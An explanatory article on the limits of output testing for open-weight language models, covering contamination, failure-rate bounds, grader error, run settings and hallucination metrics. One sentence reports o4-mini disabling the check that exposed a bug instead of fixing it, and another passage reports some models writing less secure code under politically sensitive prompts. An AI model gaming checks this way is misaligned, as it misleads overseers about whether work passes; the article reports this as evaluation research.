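# What output tests can show about open-weight AI models, and why they cannot trace behaviour to training data

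## What a downloaded model contains and what it leaves out

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The best known are language models, which take in text and produce more of it, one small piece at a time. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, the DeepSeek models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. Companies use models of this kind to answer customers, summarise phone calls and write software. Anyone who has downloaded one can give it as many inputs as they like and judge what it returns, which is called an output test or behavioural evaluation. But they usually cannot read the text the developer trained it on, and much of the current debate about open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, is about how far testing can make up for that.

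### The files, and how the developer made them

Most of the download is weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. Software needs some much smaller files to use them. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each a number. The configuration file records the shape of the network, such as how many layers it has and how wide they are, so that software can load each weight into the right position. Developers normally add a model card, a document describing the model, its intended uses and its scores on some tests.

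With these files, a computer can take any text and calculate a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model generates all its text this way, on the downloader's own machine.

Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a collection of text trillions of tokens long. Formally, this training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | tokens so far) over the whole collection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage.

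Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with the answers the developer wants. During this stage, the text predictor learns to behave like an assistant and to refuse some requests.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives scores for them from a person, another model, or a program that checks whether the code runs. These scores are the reward signal, and training uses them to make high-scoring answers more likely.

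The download normally leaves out the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, the reward signals and the training logs that would show what the developer fed in and when. Nor can anyone recover the full text from the weights. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text, at roughly four bytes each, take up 60,000 gigabytes, over 400 times as much. Models do memorise some passages, but no compression scheme could fit all of that text into the weights.

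A model card could describe what the download leaves out, but often it doesn't. Casper and colleagues give an example of how this hinders research. Several teams have tried to make models safer by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text. Some greatly reduced what a model knew about topics related to biological risk, but another team found filtering ineffective when it tried the method on gpt-oss. The difference is hard to explain because model cards often omit basic facts such as how much data the developer filtered out.

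A downloaded copy may also lack the filters that companies commonly put around a hosted model to catch harmful requests and answers. A developer can publish the filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily switch them off. Users can also fine-tune the model further and pass it on, and open-weight models often go through several rounds of this. Test results for the developer's original release may therefore not hold for the copy used in a product.

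### Three levels of access

A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, are an example. Few of the open-weight models that companies want to use are fully open, though the press often calls them "open source". When DeepSeek's R1 attracted wide attention in early 2025, EUISS (2025), the European Union's foreign-policy research institute, pointed out that it was not fully open-source because DeepSeek had not released everything.

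It helps to sort testers by what they can get at.

Someone with *output access* sees only what the model returns. Most people who use a chatbot through a website, or a product that contains a model, have this kind of access.

Someone with weight access can also see the probability the model gave to each token, including those it did not output, and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing an answer. They can change the weights and see how the model's output changes.

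*Data access* means having the training text itself. Someone with this access can search the text for a document, or remove the document and train the model again. Even then, some questions would remain, because Casper and colleagues describe the general relation between training data and a model's capabilities as unclear.

A downloader of an open-weight model has output access and weight access. This is easy to forget, and it means that the limits of output tests are not all limits of open weights. Suppose a tester worries that a model will answer some question with one particular false sentence, and suppose the chance of this is 1 in 100,000. A thousand sampled answers will miss it about 99 times in 100. With the weights, the tester need not wait for the sentence to turn up. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before,

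p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

and the computer can work that out in a single pass. The catch is that the tester has to know which sentence to ask about. But an argument that outputs cannot reveal something is not yet an argument that a downloader cannot find it out.

### Four questions about a model

People who ask whether they can trust a model are usually asking several questions at once, and evidence that answers one may not help answer another.

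Output tests can show what a model does. In November 2026 the French commentator Mendès France (2026) reported in *Europe, we have a problem* that he had put questions on subjects sensitive for Beijing to models that European companies offer, and had collected more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese. One of the models was GLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). By his count, 64% of GLM's answers in Chinese and 47% of those in English were propaganda or refusals. Readers may dispute where he drew the line around propaganda, but collecting more outputs can settle how the model answers such questions.

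*Was a given text in the model's training data?* Suppose a company tests a model on a public set of programming problems and the model does very well. If the pretraining text included the problems and their solutions, which is known as contamination, the score may reflect memory more than skill. The company cannot check, because the download does not include the training data.

*Which earlier models did it come from?* Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, sells a model called Composer 2, which it built on a base model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A model can also derive from another through distillation, which means training it on the other model's outputs.

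Output tests can reveal a behaviour without showing what caused it. Mendès France found that Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, denied that there are camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese. It never did so in French or English, though he counts only ten answers there. American models did so in 2 of 138 answers. Mistral's flagship Large 4, whose weights are open, refused in Chinese to write tributes for the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, and sometimes gave Chinese law as the reason. The Chinese text in Medium's pretraining data may have repeated the official line, or some of its fine-tuning examples may have come from a Chinese model. Either could explain the 69 denials, so we cannot use them to determine which happened.

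### Why buyers face this now

For most of 2025 this problem mainly affected researchers. By the summer of 2026 it also affected ordinary software companies, mainly because high AI bills had led them to consider open-weight models. For *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) talked to several companies that were running trials. Fitz Nowlan, a vice president at the software firm SmartBear, was testing free-to-download models such as Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek v4 to see which prompts he could send to them more cheaply. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, was evaluating an American open-weight model. She thought the Chinese ones "tend to perform better" but did not know whether she wanted to offer them to customers. Kulp notes that buyers need rigorous evaluations because they cannot inspect the training data.

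Neither downloads nor spending accurately measures how widely open-weight models are used. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), summarising a congressional report, gives Chinese models 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. But an executive at the consultancy PwC told Kulp that he did not yet see open-weight models in use at scale, and the lead economist at Ramp, an expense platform, called the growth in business spending on them "marginal but meaningful". Downloads overstate use because a downloaded model may never be used, while spending understates it because the weights are free. Airbnb and DoorDash both told investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing.

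Some companies also use these models heavily. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

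Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, relays a Politico report that two European Union bodies are also examining Chinese models: ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Centre's study includes leading American and European systems too, and examines capabilities, limitations and risks. According to one official, safety and security are not the study's main focus. The Centre runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and has not asked their developers for special access. It can test outputs without that access, but it would have to ask the developers to see the training data.

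Developers publish few safety tests that a buyer could rely on instead. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found 31 with a published safety result that it could match to the specific model, and nine of those had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

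That count covers only what companies published, and they may have tested more in private. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* allowed for the same possibility when it found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's v3.2. The total number of releases works out at about 95 per company, so it probably includes many minor variants. It may well include closed models too, because Baidu is one of the nine companies, and Stanford HAI, a university research institute, notes that Baidu used to pursue a closed-model strategy. These caveats don't help the buyer much, because a test the developer kept private is no more useful to a customer than one it never ran.

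The Airbnb and DoorDash figures come from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published on 20 November 2026. The report is a political document as well as an investigation. Both committee chairmen are Republicans. They compare Chinese AI models to the Huawei telecoms equipment that Congress later paid to remove, and they want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. The Select Committee's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), has a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted". *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven.

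Some of the disagreement is about which risk matters. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology quoted by Semafor, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, regardless of who made the model. That is a good answer to the worry about customer data flowing to China, and the committees themselves accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces this risk. But running them there does not address the worry about behaviour, because the same weights give the same probabilities in either country.

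The committees' fifth finding, on behaviour, is that Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny describes more specific evidence. Independent researchers looked at models' outputs and found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A buyer who tested only with neutral prompts would have missed this. The finding is relevant to SmartBear's trial because Nowlan was not much worried about political bias. He wanted the models for technical chores such as routing work between tools, which he thought "probably wouldn't be too tainted". He may be right about those chores, but the researchers found the problem in code, which is also technical work.

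## How far a failure rate can be trusted

A failure rate is the share of outputs that fail, over a stated set of inputs and with stated settings. Suppose a company such as SmartBear sends 1,000 of its routine prompts to an open-weight model and every answer passes. The measured failure rate is zero. But the company wants to know how often the model will fail next year, on prompts nobody has written yet, and it can only estimate that from this sample.

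### One answer is one sample

The software picks each token by probability, so a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model fails on a prompt 20% of the time, a tester who asks once will probably see it pass. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, notes that the results of two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

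Scores vary partly because the tester happened to pick these prompts, and partly because the model happened to give these answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. Imagine that the tester draws n prompts at random from a vast population of similar ones and asks each prompt K times. The variance of the average score is then

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

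Adding new prompts shrinks both terms, but running the same prompts more times shrinks only the second. Miller works through a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Running each prompt twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half, but further repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds.

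Repeated answers to one prompt share that prompt's difficulty, so they are not independent evidence about new prompts. A tester who asks ten prompts 100 times each may collect 1,000 clean answers and know very little about the eleventh prompt. Near-copies of a prompt cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about one passage, Miller found that the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) was three times what the simple formula gave.

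Repeating the same prompts is the right choice if the prompts never change. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions even when the evidence is too weak to separate them on the wider population. A company that will only ever send the same ten prompts needs to measure accuracy on those ten.

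Published results do not always let readers work out how often a model's responses are harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that cause trouble, but not how often users would receive a harmful response.

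### What a clean result allows

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

So 1,000 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The expected number of failures is then up to 3,000 in a million uses, or up to 240 a day for an assistant that handles 80,000 exchanges a day, as Airbnb's does. The true number may be zero, but these trials cannot show whether it is.

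How much comfort to take from a clean result depends on how rare the failure would be. Kaur calculates the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes every trial:

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The smallest of these tests has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. It is good at ruling out common failures. A run with no failures is about 14 times more probable if the failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%. That figure is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, so a run with no failures barely helps to tell them apart.

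The 3/n rule holds only for independent trials, but test writers often produce families of prompts from a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 526 independent ones, so even this weak correlation nearly doubles the upper limit, from 0.3% to almost 0.6%. Kaur says the adjustment is only rough.

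The rule also assumes that the test inputs resemble real use, and running more trials can't correct for inputs that don't. A model that fails only on a kind of request the test left out can pass every trial and still fail users every day. The Chinese models that wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned sensitive politics are an example. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other over three times as much as they resembled the queries. That is partly by design, because these sets imitate attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with. A buyer with an existing product can do better by drawing test prompts at random from the past month's traffic, as long as customers keep making similar requests.

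### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Someone or something has to decide whether each output passes. With thousands of outputs this grader is often another model, and it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. The observed failure rate is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

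Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of outputs, the true failure rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. In 1,000 outputs there would be about 82 real failures. The grader would catch 74 of them and wrongly flag 46 of the other 918 outputs, for a total of 120 flags. Real graders can have error rates like these. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 for GPT-5.4 when it judged whether two comments from reviews of a scientific paper were similar.

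Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw failure rate can be too high or too low. With the error rates in the example, the grader overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below one third and understates it when the true rate is higher. The overstatement is largest when failures are rare, and a model that never failed would still appear to fail 5% of the time.

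Testers can only estimate a grader's error rates, by having people label some of the same outputs, and this adds more sampling error. Suppose the 12% came from 1,000 outputs, and people had labelled another 100 real failures and 100 acceptable outputs. The formula that Lee and colleagues recommend then gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 13% for the true failure rate. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating specificity from only 100 outputs, so labelling more acceptable outputs would narrow the interval far more than running more prompts.

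The correction also fails if the grader's error rates differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two open-weight models. The grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than chance, was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models can reverse a comparison, and on the biology questions Fiedler found a corrected estimate that ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. To compare two models, a tester should label outputs from each.

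Programs also make grading mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of about 500 real software problems, and a program grades each solution by running tests on the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the newer test's tasks were also broken.

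Bad solutions can also pass. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, searched its own logs for such cases and found that o4-mini had disabled the check that exposed a bug instead of fixing the bug.

### The same weights under different settings

A failure rate depends on both the model and how someone runs it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, is useful here because it describes the setup in detail.

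CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warns that hosted services, including Z.ai's, might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A host can add its own filters or instructions.

CAISI ran a compressed version called FP8, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of the original 16. This halves the memory needed for the weights but rounds them, which can change the model's answers. CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users.

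For the maths tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. The five models in CAISI's results scored within four points of each other on each of the three maths tests, so leaving out the prompt could have put GLM-5.2 last on all three.

CAISI also used the temperature that the developer recommended. Temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of starting its answer with "Yes" when it should say "No". At a temperature of 1, it fails in 30% of answers. At zero it never fails, so the tester would miss the problem. Temperature can also change the average score. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, turning the temperature down to zero raises the expected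 score from 67% to 75%.

For tasks that involve many steps with tools, testers must also choose settings such as how much text the model may generate. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', and attributes this to differences in prompts, surrounding software and budgets.

To check its setup, CAISI reproduced the scores that Z.ai had published for a science test, GPQA-Diamond, and a maths test, AIME 2026. If the servers had been misconfigured or the compression had done serious damage, the scores would probably not have matched. This is a good check, but it shows little about whether compression changed what the model refuses or how it answers in other languages. It also cannot show that the original scores measured skill fairly, because any advantage from having seen the questions in training would appear in both sets of results.

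### How contamination raises scores

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of a maths test, to measure how much test questions in the training data raise a score. The models that had seen the test lost their advantage when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, because these models had memorised the test without becoming better at maths.

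Contamination during fine-tuning can also raise test scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies each of six tests. Its average score was 53.3%, against 42.5% for a version fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples. The effect of contamination can also be delayed. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that contaminated pretraining made little or no difference to scores on one maths test at first, and that the advantage appeared only after later training.

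SWE-bench Verified is especially likely to overlap with training data because its problems come from public code repositories. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash and found that all three could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the problem for some tasks. Memorisation particularly helps when a benchmark's grading is flawed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem did not ask for.

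### GLM-5.2 on a public and a non-public test

In PortBench, CAISI's own software test, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. CAISI has not published the test, so the solutions should not be in anyone's training data. The table gives percentage scores, with standard errors, from the GLM-5.2 assessment. It also includes scores for two older American models from CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

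| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (non-public) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

GLM-5.2 trails Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 11.8 points on the public test and 19.0 on the non-public one. If GLM-5.2 had gained more than Opus from seeing SWE-bench problems in training, its public score would overstate its ability, and the gap would widen on a test neither model had seen. The table shows this pattern, which is a reason to suspect contamination.

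The gap widens by 7.2 points, but the combined standard error of the four scores is about 6.5 points. This is weak evidence, because a difference of this size could easily be chance.

The percentage scale also exaggerates the change. Two models that differ by a fixed amount of skill will score closer together on an easy test, where both are near the top, than on one of medium difficulty. When CAISI combines tests, it allows for this by using the odds of success. Opus 4.8's odds are 2.21 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and 2.16 times on PortBench, so the gap does not widen on this measure. The calculation is rough because, on both benchmarks, CAISI counts the share of test cases passed, and a program can pass some and fail others.

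The two benchmarks also test different skills. SWE-bench Verified tests fixing bugs in large Python projects, while PortBench tests rewriting small tools in another language. GPT-5.5 scores below Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points above it on PortBench. Memorisation may have raised Opus's SWE-bench Verified score more than GPT-5.5's, or GPT-5.5 may be better at rewriting tools.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence of contamination. GLM-5.2 is only about four points behind it on the public test but 18 behind on PortBench, and the odds do not explain the difference. But GPT-5.4 mini scores almost the same as GLM-5.2 on both tests, so the pattern is not unique to Chinese models. OpenAI also found that Opus 4.5 could recite SWE-bench fixes, so it is risky to treat any Opus model as an uncontaminated baseline. At most, these scores could show that one model gained more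 from contamination than another.

A fairer comparison would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones, so that only exposure differed. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Researchers and other experts can contribute their own datasets and receive results for leading models. The programme should make future scores more trustworthy, but it cannot show how much of GLM-5.2's 75.3% came from memory.

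## Testing factual accuracy and performance across languages

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

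That question tests what a model can recall. Testers need a separate test for whether a model adds statements that a supplied document does not support, because a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. A company that summarises support calls, for example, needs to know whether the summaries contain things nobody said. An unsupported statement may still be true. If a model summarises a lease and adds the notice period that the law requires, it may be right about the law but still misreport the lease.

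### Testing answers from memory

To test recall, the tester needs questions with one short answer that will not change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only static facts, such as the capital of France, or facts that the question ties to a date, such as who was US president in 1995. The tester then switches off web search, so that the model can use only its weights, and lets it decline to answer. A grader compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

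The choice of questions affects what the score means. The FACTS team started with questions that reflected the interests of many users, but kept only those that were still hard for models. The error rate on such a test will be well above the rate on everyday questions, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will mislead a customer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a similar test of 1,000 questions, a cleaned-up version of an earlier OpenAI set.

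FACTS also includes only questions whose answers are supported by Wikipedia, because developers very probably train on it. When a model answers wrongly, it is therefore more likely to have failed to retain the fact than never to have encountered it. This is still a guess about the training data, although a reasonable one.

### How the metric changes the comparison

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 40 wrong and declines to answer 10, while Model B gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 50.

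| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong answers per question | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong answers per attempted answer | 44% | 40% |
| Wrong answers per question not answered correctly | 80% | 29% |

Model A looks far worse from the last row alone, but about as reliable as the other model from the row above it. Someone who mainly wanted answers would choose Model A, because it got 20 more questions right.

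Wrong answers per question measures how often a product's users will see errors. Wrong answers per attempted answer measures how far to trust an answer the model gives. The last rate measures how often a model makes something up, rather than admitting it doesn't know, when it doesn't have the right answer. Many published "hallucination rates" are of this kind, and readers can easily mistake them for the share of all answers that are false.

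A buyer can also choose how heavily to penalise errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining scores 0, then Model A scores 50 − 40λ and Model B scores 30 − 20λ. The scores are equal at λ = 1, and Model B scores higher when λ is greater than 1. Model B is therefore the better choice for a buyer who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a correct answer does good.

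### Results for open-weight models in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper by Declan Jackson and colleagues, describes a test run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, and Artificial Analysis (2025) published 600 of them. The test uses λ = 1, so a model's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and it runs from −100 to 100. When the test came out in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero.

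Open-weight models had reached that level by the spring of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives net scores of +6 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, +4 for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and −10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The leading closed models scored much higher, with +20 for GPT-5.5, +26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and +33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July, when Moonshot had promised but not yet released Kimi K3's weights. The table shows results per 100 questions on the original test. The wrong answers and the rate per attempt are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates, ignoring partly correct answers.

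| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong per attempted answer | Wrong per question not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 25 | 21 | 46% | 28% | +4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 44% | 39% | +6 |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 37% | 51% | +18 |

GLM-5.2 has the lowest published hallucination rate of the three, at 28%, and Kimi K3 has the highest, at 51%. But an answer from Kimi K3 is more likely to be right than one from GLM-5.2.

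Artificial Analysis described the rise from 39% for Kimi K2.6 to 51% for Kimi K3 as a regression. Wrong answers increased only slightly, from about 26 to 28 in 100 questions. The rate measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it rose mostly because Kimi K3 answered 13 more questions correctly.

GLM-5.2 still gives fewer wrong answers per question, so a buyer who weighs errors heavily enough should prefer it. The two models break even when the penalty for a wrong answer is a little over three times the credit for a right one. Both then score about −40, while a model that declined every question would score 0. A buyer who weighs errors that heavily should supply documents rather than rely on either model's memory.

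In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version of 3,000 questions, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. These two numbers imply that it got about 12% of questions wrong, out of the 21% it did not answer correctly, which gives a hallucination rate of around 57%. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, the third lowest on the list. A model of that size cannot know much, so it presumably declines to answer nearly every question.

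The new version also allows a check for contamination. Across 86 models, net scores on the published questions averaged 0.2 points lower than on the private ones. If the models had memorised the published questions, those scores should have been higher. The result covers only the first weeks after publication, and models trained later may do better on the published questions.

### Why models guess

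Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining produces false answers even when every sentence in the training text is true. Suppose the text never mentions a certain person's birthday but contains many others. A model that imitates the text learns that a date normally follows a phrase such as "was born on". Nothing in the text indicates which date is right for this person, so the model produces a plausible one and is wrong 364 times in 365.

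They also show how common such gaps should be, with an estimator that Alan Turing devised. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably do not appear at all. For arbitrary facts of this sort, with probability of at least 99%,

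error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often it is right. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays, where E is 364, the bound is about 18% minus δ if s is 20% and N is 100 million.

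The result about birthdays is a special case of a more general one. Anyone can use a model to classify statements by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. For unlearnable facts, the classifier can do no better than chance, so nearly all the model's answers will be wrong.

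*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues disagree, and give the counterexample of a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise answers "I don't know". The dispute seems to be mostly about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which would presumably include "I don't know".

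Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models often don't because of how tests are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than declining however small p is, and developers who tune a model for such tests will train it to guess. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

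They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. The net score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to the 50% threshold, which is lenient for medical or legal questions.

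*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies another pressure on models to invent answers. The people who rate answers for reinforcement learning often prefer confident, fluent ones, and the reward signal reflects this preference. A plausible invention can therefore earn more reward than an admission of ignorance.

The argument about grading shows that developers have an incentive, but not how strongly they respond to it. They can clearly reduce guessing when they want to. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 39% for Kimi K2.6, compared with 65% for its predecessor. GLM-5 scored 35 points higher than GLM-4.7 on AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis attributed to reduced hallucination. Leaderboards have also started to change. Artificial Analysis's main ranking now gives a 5% weight to avoiding wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, but it gives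 10% to accuracy on the same test and another 10% to HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions on which a wrong answer is penalised no more than declining to answer.

A company that downloads a model could catch some factual errors without waiting for better training, by asking each question several times and withholding the answer if the responses disagree. Kalai and colleagues cite methods that use such inconsistency to detect hallucinations, and the three different birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 were a sign that its answers were guesses. This check requires running the model more often and would not catch an error that the model repeats every time.

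### Testing faithfulness to documents

A buyer can run this test on its own documents. Private documents are better than public ones because the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

1. Draw documents at random from recent work and give the model the real task, such as summarising a call or answering a customer's question about a contract.
2. In some documents, delete the passage that holds the answer. The correct response is then that the document does not give it.
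3. In others, change a fact the model may know from elsewhere, such as the price of a well-known product. If the model gives the real price, it is using its memory instead of the document.
4. Split each response into separate claims, and mark each one as supported by the document, contradicted by it or absent from it.
5. Have people check a sample of the claims that the grader passed as well as those it flagged, to correct for the grader's errors.

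Measuring errors per claim can make a model look more accurate than measuring errors per summary. If 2% of claims are unsupported and each summary makes ten claims, about 18% of summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim, assuming the errors are independent. At 250,000 summaries, the volume Airbnb reported, that would be about 45,000 summaries. A team that sees only the 98% of claims supported may expect fewer mistakes than its staff find.

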